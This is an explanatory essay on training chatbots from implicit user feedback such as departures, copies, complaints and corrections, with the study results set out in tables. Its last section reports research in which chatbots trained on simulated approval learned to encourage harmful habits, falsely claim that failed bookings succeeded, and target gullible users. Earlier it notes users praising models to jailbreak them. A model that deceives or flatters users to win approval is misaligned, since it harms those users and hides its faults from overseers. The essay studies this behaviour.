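In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a follow-up with about 46,000 exchanges, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) compared the signals with users' up and down votes on individual messages. Upvoted messages weren't associated with longer conversations, so the researchers dropped conversation length as a reward. They trained chatbots on several other signals, but people rated all of these chatbots below the original language model. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, perhaps because they had learned to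 stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. All these models were much smaller and less fluent than today's, so the low ratings are weak evidence of what current models could learn.

The largest test of departures as a training signal took place on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, drew on 50 million partial conversations from the app. They trained small reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a message, whether they would press a button to get a different version of it, or both. The chatbot wrote four candidates for each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

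The researchers randomly assigned new users to one of the reward models or to none, and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model favoured | Average conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
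| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted departures lengthened conversations the most but increased return visits the least. The one that predicted requests for another version barely lengthened conversations but increased return visits about twice as much. A likely reason is that such a request is a complaint about a particular message, while a person may stop chatting for an unrelated reason, such as their bus arriving.

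Other results from Chai show that many things affect how long a conversation lasts. Deliberately delaying the chatbot's messages by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. It was also unclear which message had caused a user to leave. Treating the last two messages as failures worked better than treating only the last one as a failure, but including earlier messages didn't help.

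The app also asked users to rate some messages from one to four stars. Reward models that learned from these ratings lengthened conversations by 10% at most. This may be partly because 84% of the ratings were four stars, which left few bad examples to learn from. But conversation length isn't a fair test of star ratings, because a reward model that predicts whether people will carry on is almost certain to do better by that measure, whether or not people prefer the messages it favours.

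Random assignment makes Chai's results good evidence that these signals can change what users do. It is much harder to tell whether users benefited, because Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app, not how they felt about their time on it or what they gave up for it. A companion app can also prolong conversations by making it awkward to say goodbye.

### When a missing reaction is not a complaint

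These systems mostly treated each departure or short reply as a failure. A more careful system would also estimate how likely the person was to react at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, ImplicitRM. Its main example is a user who copies a chatbot's reply, which the paper treats as a sure sign of approval. A reply that nobody copies may still be good, because many people read a good answer and move on.

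How often people copy a good reply also depends on the request. They often copy a factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line from a casual chat. A reward model that counted every uncopied reply as bad would therefore learn to score casual conversation too low, which is a form of selection bias.

ImplicitRM sorts each case into one of four groups by whether the person likes the reply and whether they are inclined to act on their opinion.

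| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the reply | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Dislikes the reply | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

A copied reply must belong in the top left cell. An uncopied one could belong in any of the other three, so the method estimates the probability of each. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the person likes the reply and $t$ the estimated probability that they are inclined to act. Leaving out some small constants that keep the calculation stable, the probability that someone liked a reply they didn't copy is

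$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose a factual answer and a chatty reply each have a 70% chance of pleasing the person, and people copy only replies that please them. If they copy 80% of the factual answers that please them, then not copying one lowers the chance that it pleased them to 32%. If they copy only 10% of the chatty replies that please them, not copying one lowers that chance only to 68%.

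Training then goes through a repeating cycle:

1. One small network estimates $p$ for each reply, and another estimates $t$. Both take their input from a language model that doesn't change during training.
2. The method uses these estimates to work out how likely each uncopied reply is to belong to each group.
3. It adjusts both networks to fit those probabilities. The chatty reply in the example would count as 68% of a good example and 32% of a bad one, while a copied reply counts entirely as a good one.

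When training ends, the network that estimates $p$ serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, this gives the same training objective as knowing what every person really thought, provided the group probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because records of copying show only how often people copy a reply, which in this model is $p$ multiplied by $t$. If 70% of people like a reply and 10% are inclined to copy, 7% will copy it, the same share as if 10% liked it and 70% were inclined to copy. The formulas treat $p$ and $t$ in the same way, so the records alone can't show which network has learned what people like and which has learned when they act, but a modest number of explicit ratings could.

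The method also assumes that people who like a given reply are as likely to act as people who don't. This may be false for users who speak up only when something annoys them.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated reactions, not on real users' behaviour. They divided the rated replies in three datasets into liked and disliked, then hid all the dislikes and a share of the likes. This simulated data in which the only evidence is that some people copied some replies. They compared each reward model's predictions with the true labels using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

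| Dataset | Counting every missing reaction as a dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not counting every missing reaction as a dislike, an error that several older methods also avoid. The researchers then used some of the reward models to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B to handle harmful requests safely. On HarmBench, a standard test of such requests, it responded safely 84% of the time after training with the simplest reward model, 91% with the best competing one and 93% with ImplicitRM.

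The simulation left out the problem that ImplicitRM was meant to solve. Wang and colleagues hid likes at random, so within each dataset a liked reply was equally likely to be visible whatever the request, whether a factual question or casual chat. They also made simulated users twice as inclined to act on replies they liked as on replies they disliked, which fits poorly with the assumption that liking and acting are unrelated. This didn't affect the visible data, because a disliked reply leaves no trace whether or not the user is inclined to act. The results show that ImplicitRM works well when likes are missing, but not yet that it corrects for the reasons real people stay silent.

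The same reasoning could apply to complaints, if satisfied people hardly ever complain. A complaint would then be near-certain evidence of a fault, but the absence of one would mean little. If 20% of users are dissatisfied and one in ten of them complains, about 18% of the users who don't complain are dissatisfied.

ImplicitRM is harder to apply to departures because it needs at least one reaction with a clear meaning, and both satisfied and dissatisfied people leave. A developer would have to combine the departure with a less ambiguous signal, such as whether the person copied the reply first or came back an hour later with the same question.

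## How do corrections and complaints become training data?

People who are unhappy with a chatbot's reply often say so in their next message, which can be much more informative than a frown or a closed window. The nurse who asked for a one-page cover letter, for example, wrote back that the hospital paragraph had to stay. Her message shows which reply disappointed her, what was missing and how to fix it. Developers can record only that she was dissatisfied, use her words to produce a better letter, or have the model reassess each word of the first letter in light of her message.

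### How people repair conversations

Speakers constantly fix problems of speaking, hearing and understanding, which linguists call conversational repair. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied it in recordings of everyday talk. They distinguish starting a repair from completing it, because one person may start a repair and another complete it. In one recording, Ken calls a waitress a waiter, Al asks "Wait-er?", and Ken corrects himself. Al evidently knew the right word but let Ken supply it.

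Al's restraint is typical. Listeners usually let the speaker finish, often pause a moment longer, and then point out the problem without correcting it. When they do supply a correction, they tend to soften it by phrasing it as a question, such as "You mean narrow?", or by making a joke of it.

Some ways of pointing to a problem are more precise than others. "Huh?" could concern anything the speaker just said, "Who?" narrows it to a person, and "You mean X?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Schegloff and colleagues found that people prefer the more precise forms and sometimes break off a vague one to use a more precise one. Precise forms make credit assignment easier for a system that learns from conversation. Listeners also nearly always start a repair in the turn right after the problem, so a complaint most likely concerns the system's latest reply.

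But a repair doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Schegloff and colleagues found repairs where they could hear no error, and they also found that some errors went unrepaired. People also repair their own words after seeing how someone took them, as in "That's not what I meant." *Third turn repair* calls this "third position repair" and describes it as the most common kind of repair that starts after the other person has answered. If someone asks for a short history of Georgia, gets the American state and replies that they meant the country, the ambiguous request contributed at least as much to the misunderstanding as the answer did.

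Schegloff and colleagues noticed that adults seem to correct children quite freely, an apparent exception to people's reluctance to correct each other. The researchers suggest, on limited evidence, that this is one way of socialising children. People may correct chatbots just as freely.

### Repairs in chat logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations that had more than one exchange. Of these, 223 were in English and not offensive, and 77 of those contained feedback, with 101 instances of feedback in total.

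| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and says how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without saying how to fix it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The types of feedback differ in how strongly they suggest failure. A request for clarification often means the reply was on the right track but left something out. The small number of thanks is a poor measure of how often users were satisfied, because thanking a model, unlike correcting it, doesn't get them a better answer.

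Users gave older chatbots less feedback. In a sample of 100 conversations from 2019, other researchers marked 48 chatbot errors but only 11 cases of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of a chatbot and talk to it more naturally. If so, how often users correct a model will depend on what they think it can do with the corrections.

To collect feedback on a larger scale, the researchers gave the language model Mixtral descriptions of the five types and asked it to find and classify examples. The conversations they had already read contained 101 real cases. Mixtral returned 134 passages from these conversations, of which 58 were right. Some of the errors were debatable. For instance, Mixtral counted "Can I make you on my own computer?" as a request for clarification, while the human reader took it as a new question. When the researchers left out the five types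 and asked only for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched a real case.

Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi set a harder test in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations, so a detector also had to recognise ordinary messages in long exchanges. With an improved prompt, the language model GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Its overall accuracy was 42%, which is lower than a program would have scored by flagging every message, since about two thirds of them contained feedback. Human readers agreed with each other fairly well, which suggests that the messages weren't too ambiguous to label. GPT-4o-mini is now an old, small model, and current ones may do much better, but much of the training described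 below relied on models of about that age to find or use the complaints.

People can also correct a robot physically, by pushing its arm. Suppose an arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes it to one side. Jeon and colleagues model this as a choice among all the pushes the owner could have given, including none. The robot works out how each push would change the rest of its planned path, and infers that the owner probably prefers the changed path to the original. The robot can learn more from a push than from an off switch, because a push has a direction and a strength. But the two paths usually differ in several ways. If the push also brought the cup closer to the owner, the robot can't tell from that push alone whether the owner was protecting the laptop or reaching for the coffee. The owner can settle this by saying "not over the laptop".

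### Keeping only the approval or disapproval

The simplest way to train on a follow-up message is to label the previous reply bad if the user complained and good if they said thank you. KTO can then train a model on these labels without preference pairs. Developers of commercial products use similar signals. For example, the makers of the coding assistant Cursor have trained on users' dissatisfied follow-ups.

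Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied their detector to the whole LMSYS collection and extracted about 174,000 cases of feedback, with about 15 times as many negative cases as positive ones. They trained three small models to imitate about 8,400 replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers 69% to 82% of the time.

Most of that improvement probably didn't come from the praise. The models had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any decent chat data would have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen conversations instead, it beat the original in 75% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised replies. Adding complaints with KTO raised the win rate to 79%.

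*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* repeated the KTO test with two models and two benchmarks. Mistral-7B had little chat training, while Vicuna-7B was already a chatbot. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the test, each with a follow-up, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 3.1 to 3.9 with the LMSYS data and to 5.1 with WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT models. Vicuna's stayed at about 6.1, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and to 24.3 with WildChat. So training on labels of approval and disapproval didn't help the model that could already chat, and appeared to make it worse on the harder test.

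The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, on average, than randomly chosen ones. When the three researchers read some of them, they found users thanking the model for answering inappropriate requests that it should have refused. In the LMSYS conversations, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model (get around its safety training) and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would be training the model to answer such requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took their praised replies from the LMSYS collection.

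A label also doesn't identify which part of the letter caused the complaint, a problem known as credit assignment. If the nurse's complaint marks the whole first letter as undesirable, training makes its good opening sentence less likely along with the cuts she objected to. Reactions to many other letters should correct this, but slowly, even though the nurse explained the problem in one sentence.

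More recent work suggests that approval and disapproval can still be useful labels, despite Vicuna's poor results, if developers collect them carefully. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, which the researchers had filtered for reliability. The model learns to place each reply on an ordered scale rather than compare pairs of replies. It matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and using it to train a language model significantly improved performance on various tasks.

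### Rewriting the failed answer

A correction can also help produce the answer the user wanted. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, calls its approach reinforcement learning from human interaction, or RLHI. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% retried a request with feedback, 5% retried one without feedback, and 1% expressed approval. After the fifth exchange, 83% of messages retried a request with feedback.

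One user, for example, asked for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies and then complained, "i said 2000 + word". RLHI turns such a message into training data in four steps:

1. The model sees its first reply and the user's message, and writes a revised reply.
2. A reward model scores both versions, and the researchers discard the pair if the revision scores lower. They also remove pairs that show signs of a poor or unclear request, such as a very short first reply.
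3. The revision becomes the preferred reply and the original the rejected one, both as answers to the original request.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, along with a short summary of what the user seems to like, which a language model has drawn from their past conversations.

The researchers also tested a method for requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them using the summary of the user, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

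Jin and colleagues didn't compare these methods with training directly on people's ratings. The closest they came was testing them against a general-purpose reward model that had no information about the user. Such reward models usually learn from deliberate judgements, so this gives some idea of how corrections compare with ordinary ratings. All the models in the table started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column shows how often the language model o3, acting as judge, rated the model's reply above ChatGPT's original one, given the user's apparent tastes. The other two columns show results on standard tests with self-contained requests.

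| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, written without seeing the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revisions that use the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General reward model | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model that also sees the summary of the user | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

In real users' conversations, training on revisions did 4 points better than the general reward model and nearly 6 points better than training on new answers. On the standard tests, the complaints added only about a point over new answers, and the general reward model was far ahead. Part of that lead may come from the training procedure, because the reward-model runs kept generating new pairs while the revisions formed a fixed set. But the pattern also makes sense because corrections teach a model what people tend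 to leave unsaid in conversation, and carefully worded test questions already spell most of that out.

How much the revisions helped also depended heavily on the reward model that filtered them. Without the filter, they improved the model by only 2.5 points in users' conversations and 3.3 points on the standard tests. With it, the improvements were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The researchers attribute the small gains without the filter to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted the user's original request. To work well, RLHI therefore still needs a reward model that can identify good revisions.

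Another weakness is that the users were complaining about ChatGPT's replies, which Jin and colleagues replaced with Llama's to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text. A complaint that ChatGPT's essay was too short, for example, may not fit Llama's essay. This probably made the corrections less useful than they would be for a company training on its own users' messages.

Ten people compared replies without knowing which model wrote them, and 73% of the time they preferred the model trained on revisions over the original Llama. This is evidence that the model improved overall, but it doesn't separate the effect of the complaints from the effect of further training.

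Simply pointing to an error can help too, much as "Wait-er?" was enough for Ken. In a separate experiment, simulated users told the model where a mathematical solution first went wrong, with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the right answer. Training on the resulting revisions raised the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the comments came from a dataset in which people had carefully checked every step, and ordinary users who need help with a problem may not be able to find the first mistake so reliably.

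### Comparing the model with itself in hindsight

A third approach trains the model directly on users' objections, without a rewritten answer or a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model can often fix its reply once it has the user's objection. The method measures how adding the objection to the input changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its original reply, then trains the model towards those new probabilities. This is called self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger one, and here the stronger one is the same model with the objection in its input.

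A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$th token of the reply when it has read the conversation so far and the reply's earlier tokens. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives to the same token when it has also seen the user's next message. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the token the score

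$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The score, called an advantage, is positive if seeing the user's message makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

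| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with the objection | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The comma gets nearly all of the negative advantage, because the model should have stopped after "YES". Once the comma is there, "water is wet" is a natural continuation with or without the objection, so the probabilities of those words hardly change. Training then raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, which makes the model less likely to write a comma after "YES" and more likely to stop. A simple label of disapproval would also have lowered the probability of "YES", which the user didn't object to.

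On average, these adjustments have the same effect as minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i \,\|\, Q_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's full set of probabilities for the $i$th token without the user's message, and $Q_i$ is the set with it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Each update treats $Q_i$ as fixed, so training moves the probabilities computed without the objection towards those computed with it.

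The method works only if the model treats the objection as guidance. In ordinary text, "I said YES or NO only" usually follows a reply that was too long. If the model merely predicted what came before the objection, it would make the extra words more likely, and training would reinforce the fault. In the prompt, the researchers describe the objection as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. A model that is good at following instructions should then use it that way. This may help explain why Kleine Buening and colleagues saw less benefit in models that were smaller or had less training in following instructions.

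A message unrelated to the reply should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. In the researchers' examples, advantages were close to zero when a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4. When another user asked for a more formal version of an email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. The researchers show 24 messages of these two kinds, which illustrate how the method can behave but don't measure how often it goes wrong.

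### Results on benchmarks

Shi, Wang and colleagues built the *WildFeedback* dataset from feedback in real conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who used it as their main training data, report that it keeps roughly 3% of WildChat, selected for signs such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision. They trained on about 14,000 of its conversations, then repeated one model's training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

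AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with another model's and corrects for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
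| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The clearest improvement was the smaller model's 8-point gain on AlpacaEval, but that model also lost 1.2 points on maths and coding, about an eighth of its starting score there. The larger model improved on every test when trained on the selected conversations. When trained on random ones, it gained less, and its maths and coding score fell slightly. Two versions of a third model, Olmo3-7B, mostly improved by less than 2 points. Many of these changes are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them.

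The useful information must have come from the users' messages, or from how the model reinterpreted old replies in light of them, because imitating the replies alone made the model worse. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to individual users simulated by other language models. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adjusted. Real users would object less consistently, so learning from them would probably take longer.

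### Combining approval with correction

Every follow-up can give some estimate of approval, but only a few contain a usable correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines approval estimates with corrections in a system built around OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's own computer. The model runs on a server and keeps answering requests while separate programs assess its earlier replies and update it.

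A second language model, acting as a judge, reads each reply and whatever followed it, such as the user's answer or an error message from a program. It votes several times on whether the reply was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the judge finds a real correction in the message, it also condenses the correction into a short hint, and the system compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint, much as in self-distillation. "You should have checked the file first" would produce both a −1 and a hint, while "thanks, looks good" would produce only a +1.

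A bad hint can make training unstable by pulling the model towards words it would almost never use. To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues have the judge propose several hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's set of most likely next tokens the least. A larger model needed about 12 sessions to learn what users wanted when hints were picked this way, compared with about 16 when they were picked at random. The system also limits how much any one token can count. In the experiment with simulated users, it capped differences in log-probability at 1 in either direction, so the comma in the water example would have counted as −1 instead of −3.

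In the main experiment, a language model played three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. None of them mentioned these wishes in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the tested model's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row. For comparison, they tested two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee, which give the model stored information about the user without changing the model itself.

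| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing one model | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Approval only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The system learned slowly from corrections alone, but corrections sped up learning considerably when it also used approval. For a single user, though, the combined method was no faster than a memory system. Stored information takes up space in every prompt, which training avoids, but stored information is easier to inspect and delete. Training outperformed the memory system only when three users shared a model, and those users' wishes didn't conflict. The advantage might shrink or disappear if one user wanted long answers and another wanted short ones to the same questions.

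The simulated users' preferences were also unusually easy to learn, because simple rules decided whether each user was satisfied. The student objected to bold text and numbered lists, the assistant to anything under 100 tokens, and the teacher to comments without phrases like "well done!". The simulated users also asked for changes when they were dissatisfied, whereas many real users would say nothing. The experiment shows that the system can learn consistent preferences from a handful of conversations, but it doesn't show how well the system would learn from real people's vaguer and less regular complaints.

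### When corrections did not help

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* is the main evidence against expecting much from corrections. After the weak results with labels, the researchers tried using the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the original conversations, write new replies to 20,000 requests, and trained Vicuna and Mistral to imitate those replies. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw the failed reply and the complaint. In another, it answered the same requests without seeing either, and in a third it answered randomly chosen requests.

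The table gives the results for the WildChat data.

| What the model learned to imitate | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
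| Revisions that used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three, the revisions gave the best results on MT-Bench's short questions but the worst on WildBench, where they left Vicuna below its starting score. With the LMSYS data, the WildBench results followed the same pattern, but on MT-Bench the revisions helped only Vicuna. Focusing on requests where a model had failed didn't reliably help either, which is surprising, since those requests should have covered what it most needed to learn.

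The three researchers suggest that the revisions taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes, which could get in the way when a request is already clear. This might happen in the nurse's case, because her first message didn't mention the hospital paragraph, and a model trained to produce the revised letter from that message learns to guess a wish she hadn't stated. The guess is useful if most applicants would want their work experience kept, but if the complaint reflects one person's taste, the model learns to impose that taste on everyone who sends a similar request. Self-distillation carries the same risk because it also trains the model to behave as if it had already seen the complaint.

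The later studies contradict these results less directly than they seem to, partly because they make different comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare a model with itself before training. By that standard, the revisions in the 2025 study helped Mistral greatly, raising its WildBench score by about 50 points. They look bad only beside new answers from GPT-4o-mini, which taught Mistral a great deal without any feedback. When a stronger model is available as a teacher, a complaint has to add information that the teacher lacks. A model that learns from itself has no such teacher, so even a modest hint from a user may be valuable.

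RLHI is a closer comparison because it also tested revisions against new answers, and in RLHI the same model wrote both. The complaints helped by nearly 6 points in users' own conversations but by about a point or less on standard tests. This fits the 2025 study better than RLHI's overall results suggest. In both studies, complaints helped little or not at all with demanding requests that left little to guess.

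The data also differed. The 2025 study used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints, but in the densely labelled conversations the model missed most of them and produced many false positives. Jin and colleagues filtered their revisions with a reward model, and most of the benefit disappeared without that filter. Kleine Buening and colleagues got smaller gains when they replaced the selected conversations with random ones. Better selection might therefore have made some of the 2025 study's revisions more useful, though it wouldn't stop a model from learning one person's taste as a general rule.

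Vicuna and Mistral were also much weaker than the Qwen3 models. This matters less for the revisions, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them. It matters more for methods in which a model interprets complaints about its own work, because a model that can't use a complaint to improve its next reply can learn little from seeing it in hindsight. In the LMSYS conversations, which mostly involved weak models, a reward model preferred the chatbot's second attempt to its first only 58% of the time, even when it took the user's complaint into account. In WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the figure was 74%.

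Differences between benchmarks probably explain less. *DRIFT* (2025) pairs real replies that left users dissatisfied with new answers from the model being trained. Using the WildFeedback conversations, this method did better on WildBench than two other training methods. Training on user dissatisfaction can therefore improve WildBench scores, at least when the preferred answers come from the model itself. But DRIFT uses the complaint only to identify a bad reply, so its results are little evidence of whether the wording of the complaint helps. To test that, researchers could train the same model twice on the same conversations, once with the users' words and once with only a note that they were dissatisfied, and compare the results on both WildBench and real conversations.

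## How can a system avoid disapproval without behaving better?

A system can draw less disapproval by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that people overlook, excuse or keep quiet about. The second is feedback gaming, which improves the measured feedback without improving the behaviour it was meant to measure.

### Four ways to get fewer frowns

Suppose that people frown only at faults and that the system records every frown. The chance of a frown is then the product of four chances:

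$$P(\text{frown}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{noticed} \mid \text{fault}) \times P(\text{minded} \mid \text{noticed}) \times P(\text{shown} \mid \text{minded})$$

A hypothetical chatbot makes a mistake in 40% of the cover letters it writes. Its users notice 80% of the faulty letters, mind 90% of those they notice, and frown at half of those they mind. About 14 letters in every 100 therefore draw a frown (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.144). The table shows what happens when one or two of these invented numbers change.

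| Change | Letters with a fault | Letters that draw a frown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 14.4% |
| The chatbot makes half as many faults | 20% | 7.2% |
| Users notice half as many of the faults | 40% | 7.2% |
| Users mind half as many of the faults they notice | 40% | 7.2% |
| Users frown half as often when they mind | 40% | 7.2% |
| Faults rise by half, but users notice only 20% of them | 60% | 5.4% |

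If the reward depends only on frowns, the chatbots in the four middle rows get the same reward, though only the first of them is an improvement. The chatbot in the last row gets the highest reward and is the worst of all.

The nurse's cover letter could have gone wrong in any of these ways. A cheerful note saying "I've kept all your experience" might have stopped her from checking the dates. If the chatbot had told her that recruiters dislike dates, she might have noticed the gap and not minded. Flattery can have the same effect, as with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. If the chatbot had apologized effusively in advance, she might have felt rude complaining.

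A system can learn to avoid disapproval in these ways without planning to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever behavior was followed by fewer frowns, and learning to add a reassuring sentence may be much easier than learning to get every date right.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training finds such shortcuts. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and put it through a repeating cycle:

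1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, whose opening situations come from a bank of about 128,000.
2. A second language model takes the user's side and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on these labels, and the updated chatbot starts the next round.

The researchers built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating.

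| Setting | Why bad replies could earn good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Users wanted approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, including theft and drug use |
| Booking a ticket, table or room | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk users out of booking |
| Advice about a risky step | Users who took the step enjoyed it at first | Leave out the risks |
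| Political questions | Users liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of selling medicine from work. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and gave advice on hiding it.

The booking setting most resembles the cover-letter example. The booking tool always returned an error, and users tended to give the chatbot low ratings when it admitted this. When the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded, users were less likely to notice the failure. It also asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which made them less likely to mind having no ticket.

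At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore had most users give sensible feedback and only a minority, whom they call "gameable", reward the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

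In an evenly split population, the chatbot also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility and differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, the two groups sent identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to use the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

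The way Williams and colleagues chose training examples may help explain why 2% was enough. They describe using only the top sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, as positive examples, so a 2% minority who gave the highest ratings could supply up to a third of them. Something similar could happen with real reactions if only a few people react strongly and most of them want the same bad thing.

### Safeguards that backfired

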